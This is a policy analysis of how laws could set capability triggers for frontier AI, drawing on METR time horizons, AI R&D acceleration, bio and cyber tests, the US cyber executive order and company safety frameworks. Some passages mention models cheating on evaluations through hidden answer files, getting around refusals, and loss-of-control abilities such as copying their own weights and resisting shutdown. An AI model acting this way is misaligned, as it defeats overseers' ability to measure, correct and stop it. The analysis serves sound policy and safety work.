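Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

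### What a 40-hour threshold would have to specify

Before "a time horizon of 40 hours" could work as a legal test, the law, or a regulator acting under it, would have to specify at least the kind of task, the success rate, the people whose completion times measure task length, and the tools and budget the model gets.

The kind of task affects the measured time horizon most. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. The law would also need to define what counts as a single task. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

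The choice of people to time matters nearly as much. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The models performed as the contractors' times would predict. Familiarity should help less on METR's usual tasks, which are self-contained, but a law that specified only "a skilled professional" would still leave much room for dispute over whose times count.

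Even with the same people, the way their attempts are counted can change the result. Of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks in the original study, only 286 succeeded, and the method ignores how long the failures took. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failed attempts and got horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so the method is much better for measuring the trend than for placing one model above or below a threshold.

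Taking a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours, these findings give a rough idea of what each choice would do:

| Change to the test | Effect found in earlier work | Horizon, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Require 80 percent success | 4 to 6 times shorter | 4.5 to 7 hours |
| Use times from people who know the code | 5 to 18 times shorter | 1.5 to 5.4 hours |
| Include failed human attempts | 28 to 47 percent longer | 35 to 40 hours |
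| Use visual computer tasks instead of software | 40 to 100 times shorter | 16 to 41 minutes |

The ratios come from older models and other task sets, so the last column is only illustrative. Still, changing the averaging brings the model almost to the 40-hour threshold, while changing the success rate puts it nearly a year away at the current pace, and both changes are defensible.

The tools and budget are harder to reduce to a ratio. METR first tries different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each test task and checks whether it had enough tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. A tight token limit would lower the same model's horizon, much as it spoiled DeepSeek-R1's scores in the Joint Research Centre example. A law could prescribe one setup, which would make results comparable, or require the tester to find the best one, which would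 come closer to what a determined user could achieve. The second option seems better for a trigger meant to catch dangerous ability, though it would lead to disputes over whether the tester tried hard enough.

The rule also has to cover runs in which the model cheats, for example by finding the expected answer in hidden files. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers detected and scored such runs.

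Statistical error is another problem. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A 40-hour threshold would exclude this model if regulators used the central estimate, but include it if they took the more cautious approach of using the top of the interval. Much of the problem is that long tasks are expensive to time. In a January 2026 version of its task suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The new tasks extend the range, but 40 hours is still beyond the best result on them.

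### How far the measure carries over to real work

METR builds tasks with clear goals that a computer can check, and developers can train models most easily on tasks of this kind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the resulting horizons greatly overstate the length of real work tasks that models can complete. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch index and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published for tasks inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the estimates for matching models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

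The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. For the leading models of September 2026, Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate is about 12 minutes. But METR's highest result in November was 27 hours at 50 percent success, and the 80 percent horizon has usually been four to six times shorter. Using the 80 percent horizon still leaves a gap of more than twentyfold. A 40-hour threshold on METR's tasks would therefore cover models that can't reliably do anything close to a week of an employee's work.

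A task-length trigger may still be useful even if it doesn't measure performance on messy tasks. It only has to mark the point at which a danger becomes serious, which could be when models score 40 hours on clean tasks. But the legislator does need some evidence connecting the score to a danger, and the kind of evidence depends on the danger.

### Autonomy as a hazard

A time horizon resembles a general capability index because it combines many tasks into one number and does not measure any particular harm. But a 2025 report by Joaquin Vanschoren, who also worked on the Joint Research Centre proposal, lists it as a test for a specific hazard, loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

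The task suite gives some support to Vanschoren's classification. It consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that METR assembled them to indicate how far AI agents could assist in AI research. An AI system trying to escape human control would need many of the same skills, because it would have to carry out a long series of technical steps and recover from its own mistakes. The measure can also rank models differently from a general index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general Epoch index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on the software version.

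But a model that can finish a week's programming without help is also a good product, and METR's tasks don't distinguish it from one that would copy itself to another company's servers. If a time horizon were used as a trigger for loss of control, it would catch every strong coding model. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, where horizons have also grown exponentially, though from very different levels. On balance, a time horizon seems closer to a general capability index with a narrow choice of tasks than to a hazard-specific trigger.

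Autonomy can still be a hazard in its own right if the law defines it by what a system could do to escape control. Kwa and colleagues give self-replication and adaptation outside human control as examples of dangerous actions that capable systems might perform. A regulator could test whether a model can obtain computing power, copy its own weights (the numbers that training produces) and keep running while its operators try to shut it down. A long time horizon would be a sensible reason to run such tests because it makes success more likely, but it would not show that the model could pass them. Neither the time horizon nor the tests would show whether the model tends to do these things unasked.

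### Automated AI research and the slope of an index

Automated AI research is harder to classify. Writing code, running experiments and interpreting results are general skills, and improving a training method doesn't directly hurt anyone. The danger is that automation could greatly speed up AI progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which it compresses many years of progress into months. Every other dangerous ability would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare defenses or change the law. This is a good reason to treat automated AI research as a hazard, and some members of Congress want to ban AI that builds better AI. But the speedup begins when the developer uses the model internally, so a trigger that applies only at release would come too late.

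One possible warning sign is the slope of a capability index, the number of points the best models gain per year. If AI is speeding up research, the slope should get steeper. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, used the slope of such an index in judging the risk from AI research.

Anthropic has since put a similar idea into its safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold with two conditions. Overall progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

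METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for such a speed-up using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index and other evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold.

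A slope is very sensitive to small errors in the scores. Suppose the best model scores 140 one year, 150 the next and 170 the year after, so the yearly gain doubles from 10 points to 20. If the middle score should have been 152, the gains are 12 and 18, and progress is only 1.5 times as fast. If it should have been 148, the gains are 8 and 22, and progress is 2.75 times as fast. Comparing the two periods also understates AI's effect on progress if AI was already contributing to research during the earlier one.

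The slope also doesn't show what caused the speed-up, since a large purchase of chips could steepen it too. METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are not public, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A regulator using this trigger would need legal access to that evidence, and a court might too.

A threshold set at a doubling of the slope would respond late, because by then AI may already be doing much of the work of finding better methods. In Cotra's analysis, a model's abilities depend on both better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, output grows with the square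 root of labor, so two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labor and computing power matter equally, but the general point holds under any similar model.

Tests of individual models have had less dramatic results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch index, met the standard for an employee. The models failed to design useful evaluations for METR. This failure bears more directly on AI research, since Newsroom America describes the task as relevant to automating such research.

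These results can be true alongside a doubling of progress at Anthropic. Researchers can move much faster if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people choose the ideas, and the models that Epoch tested may trail those inside the companies. But a trigger that required a model to meet Epoch's employee standard would apply to none of the six models, while one based on the pace of progress might already apply to Anthropic. If the concern is that AI will advance too quickly for the institutions meant to control it, pace is the better measure, with tests of individual models to check whether AI is the cause. Such a trigger would have to cover the developer and its internal research, because a single model has no rate of progress.

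## Triggers tied to biological, chemical and cyber hazards

A model with a long time horizon can work through many steps without help, but it could be preparing a tax return or attacking a hospital. A legislator who fears such an attack can use a hazard-specific trigger instead of a general capability index. The trigger takes far more work to build, and much of that work is guessing what criminals could do and what currently stops them.

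### From a threat scenario to a threshold

The designer of a trigger starts with a threat scenario. Suppose a small criminal group wants to shut down a regional hospital's computers and demand a ransom, but none of its members can break into a defended network. The designer then names the model ability that would remove this obstacle, such as getting from one infected laptop to the hospital's main servers without expert help. Testers can't try this on a real hospital, so they need a proxy, perhaps a simulated network with similar defenses. The regulator sets the threshold somewhat below the level at which the attack becomes feasible, to leave a safety margin. Finally, someone has to judge from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold.

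A mistake at any step affects the final result. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said in Cybersecurity Dive, "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them." If the group's real obstacle is collecting the ransom without getting caught, the model's score on the simulated network hardly matters for this scenario.

The safety margin has to cover both what the tests miss and any improvement before the next test. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so they grow about 3.2-fold in six months. If a hazardous ability grew at that rate and a developer tested twice a year, the alert would have to come at less than a third of the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's safety framework has "alert thresholds" for this purpose. But few hazards have a measured growth rate, so in practice the margin is mostly a guess.

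### Ruling an ability out and ruling it in

A tester can rule out a dangerous ability by showing that the model can't provide something an attacker would certainly need. A model that fails basic questions about viruses will not be able to guide anyone through laboratory work, so a simple quiz is enough to rule that ability out. Passing the quiz proves little, because a person can know the textbook and still fail at the experiments. Showing that a model has the ability takes evidence much closer to real use, such as a trial in which novices succeed with the model and fail without it.

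A model can perform too well for its developer to rule out that it is dangerous, even though nobody has shown that it is. Claude Opus 4 was in this position in May 2025. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on the model because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. Part of the evidence came from a small trial in which people drafted plans for a bioweapons scenario. Plans by people with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while plans by people who also had the model scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about its ChatGPT agent two months later.

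A law has to specify how it treats models whose dangerous abilities have been neither proven nor ruled out, and this may matter more than the exact threshold. These models fall outside the trigger if the regulator must prove the ability, and inside it if the developer must disprove it. The second rule would probably also cover some harmless models.

The 2.5-fold figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. It could describe a rise in the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400, or from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4. The second increase is a hundred times larger in absolute terms, but a threshold written only as a multiple would not distinguish between them.

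### Biological and chemical tests

Of the tests for these hazards, knowledge tests take the fewest resources to run. The WMDP benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues published in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to hazardous but not itself hazardous. Of these, 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 concern cybersecurity and only 408 concern chemistry. Chemical weapons tend to get less attention in testing generally, and several companies use a single threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which may rest mostly on evidence about biology.

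Laboratory work is difficult mainly because experiments fail for small practical reasons that experienced workers recognize but textbooks leave out. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) measures this practical knowledge with 322 questions, many with images, about what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. Virologists wrote the questions and chose ones whose answers are hard to find online. A question usually has several correct statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting all of them and no others.

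Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, even though they could use the internet and answered questions matched to their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts. The experts scored low because the marking was strict and the questions were chosen to be hard. Still, the result makes it very hard to rule out a model as a hazard by arguing that it lacks practical knowledge.

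Even if a model gives excellent answers, a novice may not be able to use them. The novice may not know what to ask, or may spill the sample. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks that together stood in for a longer virology workflow. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The investigators did not know who was in which group and had registered their main measure of success in advance.

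In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed the core of the workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without, or about four people and five people. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with a model and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with a model, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

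These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so than the headline figures suggest. So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Even if ten people with models had completed the workflow, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. A law triggered by "a significant increase in a randomized trial" would not have covered these models, but one that exempted only models shown to less than double a novice's chances would have, because the interval extends past 2.

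The trial was also too slow for a regulator to realistically repeat before each release. It took a summer, and developers had released better models by the time the results came out in early 2026. A regulator could run a trial occasionally and use quick tests in between, provided the quick tests track what people achieve in the laboratory. Even then, the quick tests would not suit models of biological sequences, which don't answer questions in words.

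### Cyber tests

Cyber capabilities are easier to test in one respect, because the model can carry out the attack. In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or server, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. Scoring is automatic and nobody gets hurt. But each task usually tests one skill on one target, whereas a real intruder has to find a way in, steal passwords and move from machine to machine.

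The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses both capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. The institute also simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack soon afterwards.

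The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore come close to showing that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended networks, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company, which is the more worrying case. A legislator would need to decide which of these abilities the trigger should cover. An average of 22 steps could also mislead, because an attacker who stops at step 22 may have stolen nothing, while one who finishes in 3 of 10 attempts can try again after failing.

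Testers can also ask a model to find unknown flaws in real software. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack), while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. This evidence is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, because the people who maintain the software can confirm the flaw. But the number of flaws found is an awkward threshold, because it depends on how much software the model searches and how many flaws that software contains, and because the same search helps defenders repair them.

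The tester also has to decide which version of the model to test. A model trained to refuse hacking requests may score zero but still have the ability, which someone could use by getting around the refusals. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports that developers often give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testing these versions makes sense for measuring capability, but the score then applies to a model that ordinary users never get.

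### Mythos and the American government

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected partners access under Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first.

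Neither the law nor Anthropic's own policy required the company to withhold the model. Anthropic stated in the system card, its report on the model's tests, that the decision did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds. The best-known case of a developer holding back a model over a specific hazard therefore happened without a formal trigger.

The government reacted quickly. CSIS reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives about the possible effects on their sector. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, floated a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described an administration that took office promising to free AI from government constraints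 and was now preparing to become a gatekeeper.

The White House planned to issue an executive order on 21 May but withdrew it after technology executives objected and some of the president's advisers expressed doubts. The leaked draft gave the government 90 days of early access to powerful models, which was reduced to 30 days in the order President Trump signed on 2 June.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

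Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* creates an unusual hazard-specific trigger. It gave several departments 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The order mentions only cyber ability, although the name suggests a general measure. A model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The text also doesn't mention training compute, the developer's revenue or how general the model is, so read literally, it would cover a small system that did nothing except break into computers.

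The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence and cyber agency, in consultation with other officials. The phrase could refer to choosing the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both and objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes. The paper suggests that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money, should do the assessment while agencies keep the final decision.

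Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Breaking Defense (2026) described this as 30 days before publication, but those partners might receive the model well before the public does. Developers and the government choose the partners together, and the order sets no criteria for choosing them.

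Designation also brings something of a benefit, since a finding that a model is dangerous in an attacker's hands is also a reason to give it to defenders. Another section directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

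The order imposes no duty on the developer. It says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer can't use the order itself to contest the label. The order expressly makes only the access voluntary, and nothing in the text stops the NSA from testing and labeling a model already on sale.

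CSIS doubts that the order changes much in practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. If CSIS is right, the main new thing in the order is the secret threshold.

### The restriction on Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the government restricted two models without using the trigger. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the classified testing process could not have existed yet.

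The department relied on export law, a legal basis that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds novel and uncertain. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. Sending someone a model's answers over the internet also may not "release" the technology, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made that argument.

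According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently acted after another company warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. That would make its concern more about safeguards than capability. A benchmark of raw cyber ability would have given the same result whether or not the safeguards worked. The models were presumably just as good at hacking when the department lifted the restriction. It did so on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

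OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice, because any developer thinking of refusing to cooperate now knows what happened to Anthropic. The center is a left-leaning think tank and a regular critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its point. A trigger with no legal consequence can still strongly affect companies if the government holds other powers over them.

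### The unpublished framework

An official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unpublished but not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

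The available details come from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reported that the models covered must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. Nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. These conditions differ considerably from the order. "State-of-the-art" measures general ability relative to the frontier, much like the European definition of high-impact capabilities, and "national security risks" could include far more than hacking. The same sources said that companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out.

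The "closed-source" condition excludes open-weight models regardless of what they can do, even though a developer can't withdraw a model once anyone can download its weights. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework is a way to cooperate before release and was never meant for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. That is a fair description of a voluntary scheme, but it means the trigger misses open-weight models with the ability the order was written about. Officials told companies that they were considering an extension to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

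The companies knew little more than the public. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that attendees at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, and that some were relying on memory a month later. One source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may work among three or four developers who talk to officials every week, but a newcomer would have no way to tell whether it was covered.

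The NSA may not want the trigger to be very selective. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Kosiba did not say whether any company had yet provided an unreleased model. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If the reports are right, outsiders lost information that could have helped them estimate the secret threshold. A better argument for secrecy is that it might make the benchmark harder to train for.

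The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that no outsider could establish which models it covers.

### How companies and the European code word their thresholds

The table paraphrases thresholds from companies' public frameworks, in the versions published in 2025. At least one company, Anthropic, has since revised its policy.

| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
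|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that lets novices create known threats | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits operationally relevant flaws |
| Anthropic, first weapons threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons and use them | No formal threshold |
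| Google DeepMind, first uplift level | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta, "Critical" level | Would uniquely enable a listed threat scenario | Would uniquely enable a listed threat scenario |

OpenAI and Anthropic define their triggers by what a person could do with the model, while Google also considers how much harm would follow. Google's approach is closer to what society cares about, but no test of a model measures expected harm, so someone has to estimate how many attackers there are and how they would behave. Anthropic's policy has no cyber trigger, which helps explain why it did not require the company to hold back Mythos.

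The frameworks also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack, which means comparing it with everything else an attacker could use, including rival models. Once one company releases a model that enables an attack, the next company's model no longer enables it uniquely. Each developer can then truthfully report that its model adds nothing, even though the models' combined danger remains. Legislators should therefore prefer a fixed baseline, though a 2021 baseline will look increasingly odd as AI becomes an ordinary tool.

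Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Every signatory must assess four risks: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. For weapons and cyberattacks, the test is whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or significantly increases the damage they could do. The code therefore covers help to experts as well as novices, whereas the lower levels of several company thresholds above leave out help to experts.

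The code requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, make the tiers measurable and include a safety margin, but it doesn't specify the values. The code's term "significantly" is no more precise than OpenAI's "meaningful", so two signatories could test the same model, get the same results and place it in different tiers.

### Numbers and expert judgment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent. Every framework scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company will accept. The thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.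 Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards slip across the industry.

The scores also involve judgment, as the scorers acknowledge, and they measure whether a company has made a commitment in writing, not whether it keeps it. The vagueness still matters in law. California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company ignored a "meaningful" increase in risk.

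Some frameworks set numerical limits. In 2025, xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests from a set of restricted queries before release. Anyone with the test set could check this. But the limit measures how often the model refuses, so a company could meet it without making the model's underlying abilities any less dangerous.

The usual reply to demands for numerical thresholds is that expert judgment cannot be reduced to a score. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs test results with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The evidence from biology partly supports this reply. By mid-2025 a leading model had beaten 94 percent of expert virologists on a written test, but in a laboratory trial, novices using models were no more likely to finish the workflow than those without them. There is no obvious formula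 for combining these results. A company that had set its threshold at the experts' average score on the written test would have triggered it on evidence that the laboratory trial later made harder to interpret.

The reply is weaker as a defense of the current frameworks, because Stelling and colleagues would accept qualitative conditions if they were measurable. For example, a regulator could require three outside virologists, named in advance and given the full results, to agree in writing that the model would not get a novice past a specified obstacle. If they could not agree, the stricter safeguards would apply. Experts would still make the judgment, and a court could check whether the condition had been met.

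When a judgment isn't tied to published conditions, outsiders have to trust whoever makes it. OpenAI released Astra, which according to Axios was the first model to reach the company's highest cyber threshold. Outsiders can at least compare that decision with the threshold's published wording, which they can't do for a designation by the NSA.

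## Whether general scores predict dangerous abilities

A hazard test can require a summer of laboratory work or a simulated corporate network, and testers have to start again for each hazard. A general capability index costs much less because developers already run most of the benchmarks that go into it. If general scores predicted dangerous abilities well enough, a legislator could use an index as the trigger and require the expensive tests only for models above the threshold.

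That plan rests on four premises. The first is that scores on different benchmarks mostly reflect one common factor, which an index can measure. The second is that dangerous abilities rise with that factor. The third is that this relationship holds among the newest models, which matter most for a trigger. The fourth is that a model with a dangerous ability makes serious harm more likely. A hazard-specific trigger doesn't need the first three premises, but it depends on the fourth as much as an index does.

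### One common factor

In statistics, a factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain why scores on several tests rise together. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers now look for a similar factor in AI models.

Early studies differed on how many factors underlie models' benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one general factor using 591 models and 12 tests. Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose method the Joint Research Centre borrowed for its index, used a few components of benchmark scores to predict how models would perform on other tasks, including agentic ones. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, points out that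 the number of factors depends as much on the statistical rule for counting them as on the data.

Recent studies mostly find one dominant factor in benchmark scores. Zhu analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, using a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The largest factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor with 75 percent of the variance among 156 models, but it used data from the same leaderboard, so its result is not really independent confirmation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* uses a different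 collection of data and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, which falls only to 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a plain average of the others explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent, so a regulator would lose little by using a single number for them. But the eleven included three benchmarks closely related to each hidden one, and none of the twelve tests a dangerous ability.

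Much of the agreement between benchmarks arises because newer models do better at almost everything. Two tests will both rank a 2026 model above a 2023 model, even if the tests measure unrelated skills. In Zhu's data, release timing and scale alone explained 46 percent of the variation in the hidden scores. Removing the date trend lowered the largest factor's share to about 60 percent, but the uncertainty range includes no drop.

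In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the common factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance peaked at 92 percent for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64 percent after reasoning models arrived. The last period includes only four models, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Zhu's later and much larger sample still has a dominant factor, so assuming a common factor seems fairly safe for ordinary benchmarks.

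### General scores and hazard scores

The best-known evidence that hazards follow the common factor comes from *Safetywashing* (2024). In that paper, Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure safety or just general ability. They computed a general score from twelve ordinary benchmarks and compared it with scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of near-hazardous knowledge. Across 26 chat models, the rank correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (They report these figures as negative because they count a model that knows less as safer.) For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between SAT and ACT mathematics scores, two American college admission tests designed to measure much the same thing.

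These correlations are high, but a multiple-choice quiz is the type of hazard test most likely to correlate with general benchmarks, several of which are also multiple-choice quizzes. The results also give no reason to prefer an index to a compute threshold. Among models with known or estimated training compute, compute correlated with the biology scores at 0.911, chemistry at 0.830 and cybersecurity at 0.857. An index may predict better than compute now that distillation and reinforcement learning have weakened the relationship between compute and ability, but data from 2024 can't show that.

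The 26 models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. A wide range makes correlations larger, and a standard formula estimates the correlation in a narrower group:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation across the full range, and u is the spread of general scores in the narrow group divided by their spread in the full group. If r is 0.86 and the leading models are a quarter as spread out as the full set, r′ is about 0.39. The formula assumes that hazard scores scatter around the trend equally at every level of general score, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Still, an index that reliably separates small models from large ones may be little help in identifying which of five leading models is best at hacking.

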